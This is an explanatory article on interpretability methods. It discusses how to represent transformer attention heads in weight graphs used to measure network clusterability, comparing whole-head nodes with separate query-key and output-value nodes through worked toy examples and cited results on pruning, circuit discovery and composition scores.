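# Attention heads in weight graphs: one node per head, or separate query-key and output-value circuits

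## What are a weight graph and an attention head?

A weight graph represents a neural network using only its parameters. Each unit is a node, and the size of the weight between two units is the strength of the edge joining them. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, build these graphs to see whether a network divides into clusters, which are sets of nodes with strong edges to each other and weak edges to the rest of the graph. If a network divided this way, researchers could study one cluster at a time, with some confidence that the rest of the network had little effect on it. Some researchers also add a term to the training objective that rewards clustering.

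Researchers developed the method on networks made of neurons. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also contain attention heads, which carry information from one token (a word or piece of a word) to another. A head has four weight matrices. Two determine which tokens it takes information from, and the other two determine what information it takes and where that information ends up. A whole-head graph represents each head as one node, while a split graph gives each pair of matrices its own node. The same weights can fall into different clusters in the two graphs, so the choice of graph affects claims about how modular a transformer is.

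### Turning a network into a graph

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) defines a weight graph for a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Each neuron, input pixel and output score is a node, and only nodes in adjacent layers can share an edge. The weight of an edge is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so a strongly inhibiting connection counts as much as a strongly exciting one. The edges have no direction. The graph omits biases, which are the constants that neurons add to their inputs, and any neuron left with no connections after pruning (deleting small weights late in training).

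In the weight graph of a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, each node is a channel, meaning the whole map of responses that one filter produces. The weight of the edge from one channel to another is the sum of the absolute values of all the filter weights between them. A node can therefore represent many units and an edge many weights, which is some precedent for treating a whole attention head as one node.

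To score a proposed division of the graph into k clusters X₁, …, X_k, Filan and colleagues use the normalised cut, or n-cut. The degree of a node is the total weight of its edges. The volume of a cluster, vol(X), is the sum of its nodes' degrees, and W(X, X̄) is the total weight of the edges that run from X to nodes outside X. Then

n-cut(X₁, …, X_k) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

and a low value means a clusterable network. The formula is easier to read as a probability. Cut every edge into two stubs, one attached to each end, and let each stub keep the full weight of the edge. Pick one of the k clusters at random, then pick one of its stubs with probability proportional to weight. The chance that the stub belongs to an edge leaving the cluster is the n-cut divided by k. Multiplying every weight in the network by the same number leaves the n-cut where it was, as the earlier version of the work,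 *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), notes, so the weights cannot lower it just by shrinking together.

In a made-up network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, each input connects to its own hidden neuron with weight 3 and to the other with weight 1. Each cluster contains one input and its own hidden neuron. Every node has degree 4, so each cluster has volume 8. The two edges between clusters have total weight 2, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Dividing by the number of clusters gives 0.25, the fraction of the total edge weight that crosses between clusters.

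Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so an exact search is impractical for all but small networks. Filan and colleagues approximate it with spectral clustering. They put the edge weights into a matrix A and the node degrees into a diagonal matrix D, form the normalised Laplacian D⁻¹(D − A), and take the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. A node's entries in these eigenvectors are its coordinates in k-dimensional space, where nodes with strong edges between them tend to be close together. (If a graph consists of k pieces with no edges between them, the k smallest eigenvalues are all zero and all the nodes in a piece have the same coordinates.) The k-means algorithm then groups the points into k clusters, with k mostly set to 12. Some networks trained with a penalty on squared weights had an n-cut near zero because a few neurons were almost disconnected from the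 rest, and the researchers retrained those networks rather than count them as modular.

A low n-cut alone is weak evidence that training has organised anything, because a layer with a few large weights and many tiny ones will look fairly clusterable however the weights are arranged. So Filan and colleagues randomly shuffle the entries of each layer's weight matrix, cluster the shuffled network and compute its n-cut, repeating this 50 times. They call a low n-cut *absolute* clusterability and an n-cut below those of the shuffles *relative* clusterability. They report relative clusterability as a p-value and as a number of standard deviations from the average shuffle. In the two-by-two example, there are six ways to place two 3s and two 1s. Two of them give an n-cut of 0.5, and the lowest possible n-cut for each of the other four is about 1.07. Since a third of the arrangements do as well as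 the original, its low n-cut is no evidence of learned structure.

Real networks pass the test more convincingly, though the effect is modest. Filan and colleagues trained and pruned perceptrons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and divided each into four clusters. With dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons, the average n-cut was 1.84, against 2.04 for the shuffles, and all ten networks had lower n-cuts than all 320 of their shuffles. Without dropout, the averages were 2.00 and 2.04, and seven of the ten networks had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles. Dividing the dropout figures by four gives the share of edge weight that crosses between clusters, which is about 46% for the trained networks and 51% for the shuffles. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", which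 seems right. The result also depends on the number of clusters. With only two, none of the networks trained on MNIST, or on the similar Fashion-MNIST, was significantly clusterable.

### A score that training can raise

Spectral clustering suits a finished network better than one in training, because k-means assigns nodes to clusters in discrete jumps. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, wanted a quantity that gradient descent could push up directly. Their clusterability score takes a weight matrix W, whose entry Wᵢⱼ connects input i to output j, and an assignment of the inputs and outputs to clusters:

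C = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ² · [i and j in the same cluster] / Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ²

The bracket equals 1 when the two ends of a weight are in the same cluster and 0 when they are not, so C is the share of squared weight that lies inside clusters. C is 1 when no weight crosses between clusters, and about 1/k for a random matrix with k equal clusters. Golechha and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide a network into two clusters, after training it in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. C was 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance.

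Squaring makes the score less sensitive to small crossing weights than the n-cut is. In the two-by-two example, C is (9 + 9) / (9 + 9 + 1 + 1) = 0.9, so only a tenth of the squared weight crosses, compared with a quarter of the plain weight. When the clusters are fixed, C is a smooth function of the weights. Its derivative with respect to a weight w is 2w(1 − C)/S if w lies inside a cluster and −2wC/S if it crosses, where S is the total squared weight. Raising C therefore enlarges the inside weights and shrinks the crossing ones, and it has the largest effect on weights that are already large.

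The score applies to one matrix at a time. For a cluster to run through several layers, the outputs of one matrix must keep their cluster labels when they become the inputs of the next. This is simple in a stack of perceptron layers. Filan and colleagues measured networks, mostly image classifiers, built from dense and convolutional layers, so they did not have to decide how to treat an attention head.

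### One attention head, step by step

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. The network keeps a running vector at every token position, 512 numbers long in the original model. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the vector the residual stream and describe it as the network's communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Most transformers also normalise the vector around each layer. Elhage and colleagues fold nearly all of this normalisation into the neighbouring weights, and the formulas below ignore it.

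Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i. A single head does the following.

1. It multiplies xᵢ by three matrices to get a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. These vectors are much shorter than the residual stream, 64 numbers in the original model. Each coordinate of a query, key or value is a channel of the head (a different thing from the channels of a convolutional network).
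2. For a receiving position i and a source position j it computes a score, the dot product qᵢ · kⱼ divided by √d, where d is the number of channels in the query and key. If the entries of both vectors behave like independent random numbers with variance 1, the dot product has variance d, and the division brings it back to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without it large scores would drive the next step into a region where gradients almost vanish.
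3. A softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights that sum to 1: Aᵢⱼ is the exponential of the score for j divided by the sum of the exponentials over all available positions. In a language model that predicts the next token, position i may draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the network sets the other scores to minus infinity first. The matrix A is the attention pattern.
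4. It adds up the values, weighted by the attention pattern: rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
5. It multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O, which brings it back to full length, and adds W_O rᵢ to the residual stream at position i.

A layer holds several heads, eight in the original model, which run in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues join the results of all heads end to end and multiply them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as giving each head its own slice of that matrix and summing the outputs. Heads in the same layer therefore have no connections to each other, and a weight graph can draw each one separately.

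The four matrices also combine in pairs. Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score gives

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ / √d

and substituting the value into the output gives

output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

The product W_Qᵀ W_K is the head's query-key (QK) circuit, and W_O W_V is its output-value (OV) circuit. Query and key weights enter the computation only through the first product, and value and output weights only through the second. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) restate this in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, where they analyse which weight changes leave a language model's behaviour unchanged.

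Both products are square matrices as wide as the residual stream, but their entries mean different things. The entry in row a and column b of the QK product multiplies two inputs, coordinate a at the receiving token and coordinate b at the source token, and gives how much the score rises when both are large. The corresponding entry of the OV product multiplies one input, as an ordinary weight does, and gives how much of coordinate b at the source token is added to coordinate a at the receiving token, per unit of attention. In the original model each product would have 512 × 512 entries, over 260,000, computed from about 65,000 weights, so the entries are far from independent. No sensible implementation multiplies the matrices out, but Elhage and colleagues do so in their mathematical analysis because it separates which tokens a head moves information from and what information it moves.

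### Why a neuron fits the graph

A neuron computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where f is a fixed function such as setting negative numbers to zero. Each input has exactly one weight and affects the neuron only through this sum. Because f acts after the inputs are added together, even a strongly nonlinear f does not change their relative effects. If a small change in x₁ moves the output twice as much as the same change in x₂, then w₁ is twice w₂, and that ratio holds for every input the network could receive, as long as f is not flat there. An edge of weight |w₁| is therefore a fair but rough measure of how strongly x₁ affects the neuron. It is rough because the graph contains no data, so an edge from a neuron that never fires can look as strong as an edge from one that fires often.

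The neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers fit into a weight graph just as well. Each layer applies the same two matrices, with a nonlinear function between them, to each position separately.

An attention head's output at one token is a sum of values, each multiplied by an attention weight, and each attention weight comes from the product of a query and a key. Without the softmax, every term of the output multiplies three entries of the residual stream together. How much the output moves after a small change in a coordinate used to compute the query therefore depends on the keys and values at other tokens, so no fixed number describes that coordinate's influence. The same coordinate may also contribute to the query, the key and the value at once, with three unrelated weights. The softmax adds a further dependence, because it makes each attention weight depend on all the scores for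 that position.

In *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023) build graphs of networks as input for other networks. They distinguish a computation graph, which has an edge for every use of a parameter, from a parameter graph, which has one edge per parameter. The two graphs are the same for a multilayer perceptron but differ for a convolution. For example, a filter with 4 weights, moving two pixels at a time across a 4 × 4 pixel image, needs 16 edges in the computation graph but only 4 in the parameter graph. Attention heads also reuse their weights, applying the same ones at every token.

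But reuse alone causes little trouble, since Filan and colleagues clustered convolutional networks without much difficulty. A convolution combines the same relative positions in every image, so its output is still a function of one weighted sum. Elhage and colleagues compare attention to a convolution with "dynamic, soft, possibly semantic positions". The positions are dynamic because which tokens a head combines, and in what proportions, depends on the text it is processing. A graph built from weights alone doesn't include that text, so it can't show which tokens the head combines.

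### The example head

The difficulty is easier to handle with a head small enough to compute by hand. The following head is an invented example rather than one from a trained model.

The residual stream has four coordinates. Coordinates 1 and 2 belong to cluster A, and coordinates 3 and 4 belong to cluster B. The head has a single channel, so its query, key and value are each one number and √d is 1. It has four non-zero weights, all equal to 1:

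| Part of the head | Coordinate | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Query reads | 1 | A |
| Key reads | 2 | A |
| Value reads | 3 | B |
| Output writes | 4 | B |

The head's QK product has one non-zero entry, which pairs coordinate 1 at the receiving token with coordinate 2 at the source token. Both coordinates are in cluster A. Its OV product also has one non-zero entry, which carries coordinate 3 at the source token to coordinate 4 at the receiving token. Both of these are in cluster B.

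Suppose the head runs on two tokens, an earlier one holding (0, 2, 5, 0) and the current one holding (1, 0, 1, 0). The query at the current token is 1. The keys are 2 for the earlier token and 0 for the current one, so the scores are 2 and 0, and the softmax turns them into attention weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The values are 5 and 1. The head adds 0.88 × 5 + 0.12 × 1, or about 4.52, to coordinate 4 of the current token.

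Setting coordinate 1 of the current token to 0 makes both scores 0, so the two tokens get equal attention and the head writes 3 instead of 4.52. A coordinate in cluster A has changed what the head writes in cluster B, although neither product has an entry that joins the two clusters.

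## What does a graph show when each head is one node?

The simplest way to draw the example head is as one node with an edge to each of its four coordinates. This gives a path from coordinate 1 through the head to coordinate 4, which fits the calculation above, where changing coordinate 1 changed what the head wrote in coordinate 4. Using one node per head also matches the structure of a transformer layer, because researchers can remove one head without disturbing the others in the same layer.

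### Removing one head at a time

A head can be removed alone because the layer's output is a sum of separate head outputs. Elhage and colleagues derive the sum by cutting the layer's output matrix W_O into blocks of columns, one for each of its H heads. With the heads' results r¹, r², …, r^H stacked in one long vector,

W_O [r¹; r²; …; r^H] = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + … + W_O^H r^H

The two sides are equal because each column of a matrix multiplies exactly one entry of the vector, so the columns for one head multiply only that head's result.

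Suppose a second head runs beside the example head. At the current token, the example head's result is 4.52, which it writes to coordinate 4 with weight 1. The second head's result is 2, which it writes to coordinate 2 with weight 1 and to coordinate 4 with weight 3. Stacking the results and multiplying by the output weights gives 2 at coordinate 2 and 4.52 + 6 = 10.52 at coordinate 4. Adding the separate outputs (0, 0, 0, 4.52) and (0, 2, 0, 6) gives the same vector. Deleting the second head removes only (0, 2, 0, 6) from this sum. The example head's attention pattern doesn't change, because both heads compute their patterns from the residual stream before the layer.

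Deleting a head's output affects later layers because it changes the residual stream they read. Elhage and colleagues control for part of this when they ablate heads (switch them off to measure the effect). They record every attention pattern in a normal run, then rerun the model with those patterns fixed while deleting the heads' outputs, so the deletions can't change where later heads attend.

A head is also the smallest part of the layer with its own attention pattern. All the channels of its value vector come from the same source tokens in the same proportions, so one channel can't draw on the start of a sentence while another draws on the previous word. This is a reason to keep the channels in one node, even when a head has several functions.

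### Heads as units in pruning and circuit discovery

Researchers prune whole heads to make models smaller. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) defines a head as its slices of the query, key, value and output matrices, and prunes it by setting those slices to zero. The paper credits Michel and colleagues with showing that many heads can be removed with little loss of accuracy, and Voita and colleagues with learning which heads to remove during training.

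Their own method uses only weights, as a weight graph does. For each channel of a head, they compute the norm of its weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) in each of the four matrices. A norm adds to the head's score only if it is more than two standard deviations above the average for that matrix, and it adds only the excess. They remove the heads with the lowest scores first.

Dewage and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. On OPT-6.7B, a language model with 32 layers of 32 heads, perplexity was 18.5 after they removed an eighth of the heads, 27.9 after a quarter and 152 after half. No other method they tested did better on that model. On Llama 3 8B, however, removing half the heads gave a perplexity of 7,227, compared with 47.9 for a method that uses gradients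 computed on sample text. Raising the threshold to 2.5 standard deviations lowered the perplexity to 283, still far worse than 47.9. Large weights are therefore an unreliable guide to which heads matter, and a weight graph is built only from weights.

Researchers in circuit discovery look for a small part of a network that is enough to perform one task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes the graph most of them use. Its nodes are attention heads, feed-forward blocks, the input and the output, and each component has an edge to every later one. The paper credits ACDC, an automated search that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, with making this graph standard. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, also lists attention heads among the basic objects of study.

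Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. ACDC goes through the edges one at a time. It replaces the signal along each edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt and deletes the edge if the model's output barely changes. Repeating the search with words of different frequencies and with fresh samples produced 75 circuits.

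On average, the circuits kept 31% of the edges in the smallest model and 2.8% in the largest. In the four larger models, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, and removing the circuit's edges left accuracy at or near zero in all 75 cases. A graph of whole heads is therefore detailed enough to locate the parts of a model that this task requires.

Accuracy depends on which of a head's edges are kept, though. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher. Different searches can also select different edges without much effect on performance. In the largest model, the circuits from two searches on words of similar frequency shared on average only about 38% of their combined edges, yet performed about equally well. Makou and colleagues also cite evidence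 that backup heads do more when an important head is missing, so a small drop in accuracy after an ablation doesn't prove that the head did nothing.

These results support treating the head as a unit in experiments on a running model. They give weaker support for doing so in a weight graph, whose edges come from parameters alone, because a component can be easy to switch off as a whole even if its weights connect it to several clusters.

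### Edge weights for a whole head

A weight graph needs a number for each edge between the head and a coordinate of the residual stream. A simple rule is to take the norm of all the weights that the edge stands for. For coordinate c,

edge into the head = √(‖W_Q[:, c]‖² + ‖W_K[:, c]‖² + ‖W_V[:, c]‖²)

edge out of the head = ‖W_O[c, :]‖

Here W_Q[:, c] is column c of the query matrix, which contains the weights from coordinate c to every query channel. The key and value terms work the same way. W_O[c, :] is row c of the output matrix, which contains the weights from every value channel to coordinate c. A coordinate that the head both reads from and writes to has one edge in each direction. In the original transformer, this rule turns a head's 131,072 weights into 1,024 edges. Each incoming edge stands for 192 weights, and each outgoing edge stands for 64.

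Filan and colleagues merged the weights of a convolutional filter by adding up their absolute values. Norms suit the clusterability score better, because the square of a norm is the sum of the squared weights. A head's squared edges therefore add up to the total of its squared query, key, value and output weights, and clusterability is still a share of the squared weight in the actual network.

The example head has four edges of weight 1, two to coordinates in cluster A and two to coordinates in cluster B. Whichever cluster the head joins, two edges are internal and the other two cross, so

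C = (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.5

With two clusters, a head that joins the better one always scores at least half, because that cluster contains at least half of the head's squared weight. Random weights would also score about half. Yet this head is far from random, since its query and key are entirely in A and its value and output are entirely in B.

The choice of cluster would matter a great deal if a training term rewarded a higher C. If the head is in A, its value and output weights cross between the clusters, and shrinking them to zero would stop the head from writing anything. If the head is in B, its query and key weights cross instead, and shrinking those to zero would make it attend equally to every token. Either change would raise C to 1, and the ordinary training loss would have to prevent it if the head was useful.

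### What one edge leaves out

The edge into a head combines the query and key weights, which affect where the head attends, with the value weights, which affect what it copies. With a single channel, a coordinate with query weight 3, key weight 0 and value weight 4 has an edge of weight √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5. A coordinate with value weight 5 and zero query and key weights has the same edge weight, although it has no effect on attention.

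Two heads can have the same graph but write very different outputs. If we swap two of the example head's inputs, so that the query reads coordinate 3 and the value reads coordinate 1, the graph doesn't change, because coordinates 1 and 3 each still have one edge of weight 1 to the head, and C is still 0.5. On the same two tokens, (0, 2, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), the query at the current token is still 1 and the keys are still 2 and 0, so the attention weights are still about 0.88 and 0.12. But the values are now 0 and 1, so the head writes 0.12 to coordinate 4 instead of 4.52.

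All four coordinates look alike in this graph, apart from the clusters they started with. Each is connected to the same node by an undirected edge of weight 1, so the edges give a clustering algorithm no basis for pairing coordinate 1 with coordinate 2 rather than with coordinate 3.

The graphs that Makou and colleagues searched also have a single edge from each earlier component to each head, rather than separate edges for the head's query, key and value inputs. This can be seen from the 1,324 edges they report for Pythia-70m. The model has six layers, each with eight heads and a feed-forward block that all read the same input. Single edges give exactly that total, while separate edges would give 3,580.

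Other methods keep a head's inputs separate. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) calculates separate ratios for an earlier component's contributions to a head's query, key and value, but only one ratio for its contribution to a feed-forward block. It traces these routes because a head that contributes little to the final output directly can still be critical by shaping the queries or keys of a later head. Elhage and colleagues also measure the three routes separately, using composition scores.

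### Heads that share keys and values

The whole-head graph relies on each head having its own query, key, value and output matrices. This is true of the original transformer and of GPT-2 and Pythia, two of the standard test cases for circuit discovery, but not of most recent open models.

A language model that writes text one token at a time stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and loads them again for each new token, which limits how fast it can generate text. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced grouped-query attention to reduce the amount loaded. In this method, a layer's H query heads form G groups. Each query head has its own query matrix and its own slice of the output matrix, but all the query heads in a group share one key matrix and one value matrix. The stored keys and values are therefore smaller by a factor of H/G than in ordinary multi-head attention,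 where G equals H. If G is 1, all the query heads in the layer share one key matrix and one value matrix, an older design called multi-query attention.

In tests by Ainslie and colleagues, the savings reduced quality only slightly. They took T5-XXL, a large model with multi-head attention, averaged the key matrices and, separately, the value matrices within each group, then trained the model for another 5% of its original training steps. With eight groups, its average score on seven summarisation, translation and question-answering tasks was 47.1, compared with 47.2 for the original, while the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds. With one group, the score was 46.6 and the time 0.24 seconds.

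In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka counts the attention designs in the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka's catalogue of 138 models, most of them open. Grouped-query attention and its close relatives appear in 96 entries, including Meta's Muse Spark Open, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 and MiniMax M3.1-Flash. Classic multi-head attention is the main mechanism in only 4. One of the 96, Inkling 2 Mini, is listed in the gallery with 24 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so three query heads share each key matrix. Another 36 entries use multi-head latent attention, in which all the heads of a layer compute their keys and values from one compressed vector per token, so they all share the matrix that does the compressing.

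Sharing doesn't affect the addition of head outputs. Each query head still has its own attention pattern and output slice, so a researcher can still delete its output alone. But deleting one of the shared weights affects several heads at once. Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *QK-Wanda*, work out the cost of such a deletion as the total squared change in the products of queries and keys, before the softmax. For a weight w that connects coordinate j to channel i,

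cost of deleting a query weight = w² · ‖xⱼ‖² · ‖kᵢ‖²

cost of deleting a key weight = w² · ‖xⱼ‖² · Σₕ ‖qᵢʰ‖²

where the norms run over all the tokens in a sample text and the sum runs over the query heads h that share the key. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key heads, so there the sum has four terms. A key weight in that model is part of four heads at once, and a graph with one node per head has to decide where to put it.

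Suppose two query heads share the example head's key weight, which reads coordinate 2 in cluster A, and its value weight, which reads coordinate 3 in cluster B. One head has its query and output weights in A and belongs to A. The other has its query and output weights in B and belongs to B. All six weights are 1. Their clusterability depends on how the graph treats the shared pair:

| Treatment of the shared weights | Total squared weight | Squared weight inside clusters | Clusterability |
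|---|---|---|---|
| Copy them into both heads | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Give each head half of their squared weight | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Merge both heads into one node | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |

Copying counts the same parameters more than once. A group in Llama 3.1-8B has ten matrices of equal size (four query, four output, one key and one value), but giving each of the four heads its own copy of the key and value matrices makes sixteen. Copying also gives contradictory signals in training. The shared key weight is internal for the head in A but crosses between clusters for the head in B, so a term that rewards clusterability would push it both up and down.

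Dividing the squared weight keeps the total correct. Dewage and colleagues similarly split the score of the shared matrices equally among the query heads that use them when scoring heads for pruning. The weights themselves stay shared, however. When they prune a query head, they set its query and output slices to zero but keep the shared key and value weights until every query head in the group has been pruned. This is one reason removing half the heads saves only about 8% of the parameters in their grouped-query models, compared with up to 16% in models with multi-head attention.

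Merging the group into one node makes the node self-contained again. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) prunes this way, removing a key-value head together with all the query heads attached to it. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026), which sorts heads by how much of the text they need to attend to, tests each query head separately but gives the whole group one label. A merged node has several attention patterns, though, and in the two-head example it doesn't show that one head mostly belongs to A and the other to B.

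If the shared key and value matrices were drawn as separate nodes, each weight would appear once and the query heads would stay apart, but the graph would no longer have one node per head.

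## What changes when the query-key and output-value circuits are separate nodes?

A split graph gives each head a QK node for its query and key weights and an OV node for its value and output weights. The rule for edge weights is almost the same as in the whole-head graph, except that value weights no longer share an edge with query and key weights:

edge between coordinate c and the QK node = √(‖W_Q[:, c]‖² + ‖W_K[:, c]‖²)

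edge into the OV node = ‖W_V[:, c]‖

edge out of the OV node = ‖W_O[c, :]‖

The squared edges still add up to the head's total squared weight. The example head now has a QK node with edges to coordinates 1 and 2, both in cluster A, and an OV node with edges to coordinates 3 and 4, both in cluster B. If the query reads coordinate 3 and the value reads coordinate 1 instead, each node has one edge to each cluster, and clusterability is only 0.5. These two heads had identical whole-head graphs, although they wrote 4.52 and 0.12 on the same text.

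Splitting each head into a QK node and an OV node still leaves some nodes sharing weights. In grouped-query attention, several QK nodes would contain the same key matrix, and several OV nodes would contain the same value matrix.

### Three ways for one head to feed another

Heads in different layers interact when a later head reads what an earlier head wrote to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three kinds by which of the later head's inputs uses the earlier head's output. Query composition changes what the later head searches for, and key composition changes which tokens match the search. Value composition changes what the later head copies from the tokens it attends to.

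Their score for each kind uses the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Writing W_QK for W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV for W_O W_V, and marking the earlier head's matrix with a prime, the scores are

query composition = ‖W_QKᵀ W′_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W′_OV‖)

key composition = ‖W_QK W′_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W′_OV‖)

value composition = ‖W_OV W′_OV‖ / (‖W_OV‖ · ‖W′_OV‖)

The first two differ only by a transpose, because the receiving token multiplies the QK product from the left and the source token multiplies it from the right.

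Suppose a head before the example head copies coordinate 1 to coordinate 2 with weight 1. The example head's key reads coordinate 2, so the key composition score is 1. Its query and value read coordinates 1 and 3, where the earlier head writes nothing, so the query and value composition scores are 0. In a whole-head graph, the path runs from the earlier head through coordinate 2 to the example head. In a split graph, it runs from the earlier head's OV node through coordinate 2 to the example head's QK node. A researcher can also leave out the coordinates and use the scores as direct edges between nodes, with the advantage that rotating the residual stream doesn't change them.

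Induction heads, which continue repeated text, depend on key composition. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that came after the current token last time, and makes that token more likely to come next. In a text that contains "red door" and later "red" again, this takes two heads:

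1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "door" now also holds a record of "red".
2. At the second "red", the induction head's query encodes "red". Its keys encode the records that the previous-token head wrote, so the score is highest at "door".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "door" and raises its probability as the next token.

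The whole-head graph has an edge from the previous-token head to the induction head, which would look the same if the previous-token head supplied the content to copy. In the split graph, the edge ends at the induction head's QK node. This lets us predict more specifically that, without the previous-token head, the induction head would attend to the wrong tokens but still copy whatever it attended to.

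Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in a two-layer model made only of attention heads. Their original diagram showed hardly any other composition, but they later found a bug in the code that computed the norms. The corrected diagram still has the edge from the previous-token head and also shows two of the induction heads relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

A pair of heads can also use all three routes at once. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on short sequences that contain two names and then repeat one. The model has to output the other name. Adhikari subtracted the first head's output from the second head's query, key and value inputs, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the query, 93% for the value and 27% for the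 key.

A whole-head graph has one edge for the query, key and value routes together. A split graph separates the value route but still merges the query and key routes, whose effects differed by a factor of nearly four. A graph would need labelled edges or separate query and key nodes to distinguish those two.

### Weaknesses of the composition score

The score always lies between 0 and 1, but real heads can use only a small part of that range. The blog post *formalizing composition* shows why with the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into components that each read one direction, scale it by a number called a singular value, and write another direction. If the later matrix B has singular values σᵢ and the earlier matrix A has singular values τⱼ, then

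‖BA‖² = Σᵢⱼ (σᵢ τⱼ)² cos² θᵢⱼ

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the direction that component i of B reads and the direction that component j of A writes.

GPT-2 small has a residual stream 768 numbers wide. If two of its heads have 64 equally strong components each, and the later head reads exactly the subspace that the earlier one writes, the score is 1/√64, or 0.125. If the heads point in random directions, each squared cosine averages 1/768 and the score is about 0.036. A score of 0.1 would therefore indicate strong composition, even though it looks low on a scale from 0 to 1. Nick Turner and Jack Strand, whose proposal the post describes, replace the denominator with √Σᵢ(σᵢ τᵢ)², pairing the singular values in order of size, so that the perfectly matched heads score 1.

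Elhage and colleagues instead subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape. They remark that most pairs of heads composed much less than random matrices, so zero on the adjusted scale doesn't mean an absence of composition. (The remark accompanied the diagram with the bug, so it may not hold for the corrected scores.)

Large singular values also dominate the sum, so two heads can score highly because one or two strong directions line up. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) proposes the projection kernel, which ignores singular values. It sums the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces, such as the one an earlier head writes to and the one a later head's query reads from. For GPT-2 small it ranges from 0 to 64, and random subspaces average about 5.3.

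Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures give similar rankings, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations are between −0.25 and 0.19. A graph that keeps only its strongest edges would therefore keep very different edges depending on which measure is used.

Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled 36 of the model's 144 heads by function, mostly from earlier research on one task, and tested which measure was better at picking them out. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.25. The projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The labels are biased towards heads relevant to that task, so the test could miss other real interactions. The projection kernel also ignores the size of the weights, so a head with tiny weights pointing in the right directions would have strong edges.

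Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied the task of completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". A mover head copies a name to the output, and inhibition heads use query composition to steer the mover head away from the repeated name. They found that head pairs known to interact in this way did not reliably have higher composition scores than random heads.

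They then scored the singular components of each head separately. One component of an inhibition head in layer 8 had a composition score with the mover head five standard deviations above the average. Deleting the top component of an inhibition head generally reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, though for one head it had little effect. So two heads can be connected through a single direction out of 64, and one score for the whole product can hide this. The method worked for query and value composition but not for key composition, which induction heads use.

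### The edge between a head's two nodes

The composition scores describe edges between different heads, but the split graph also needs a rule for the two nodes of the same head. If no edge joins them, all four of the example head's weights lie inside clusters, and

C = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1

By this score the clusters are completely separate, but setting coordinate 1 to zero changed what the head wrote to coordinate 4 from 4.52 to 3. The graph omits this effect because a QK node writes nothing to the residual stream, so every path into a QK node ends there. One of these paths, from a previous-token head into an induction head, is essential to the model's prediction.

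A coupling edge between the two nodes can represent this dependence. If its weight is c, the QK node is in cluster A and the OV node is in cluster B, the coupling edge crosses between clusters and

C = 4 / (4 + c²)

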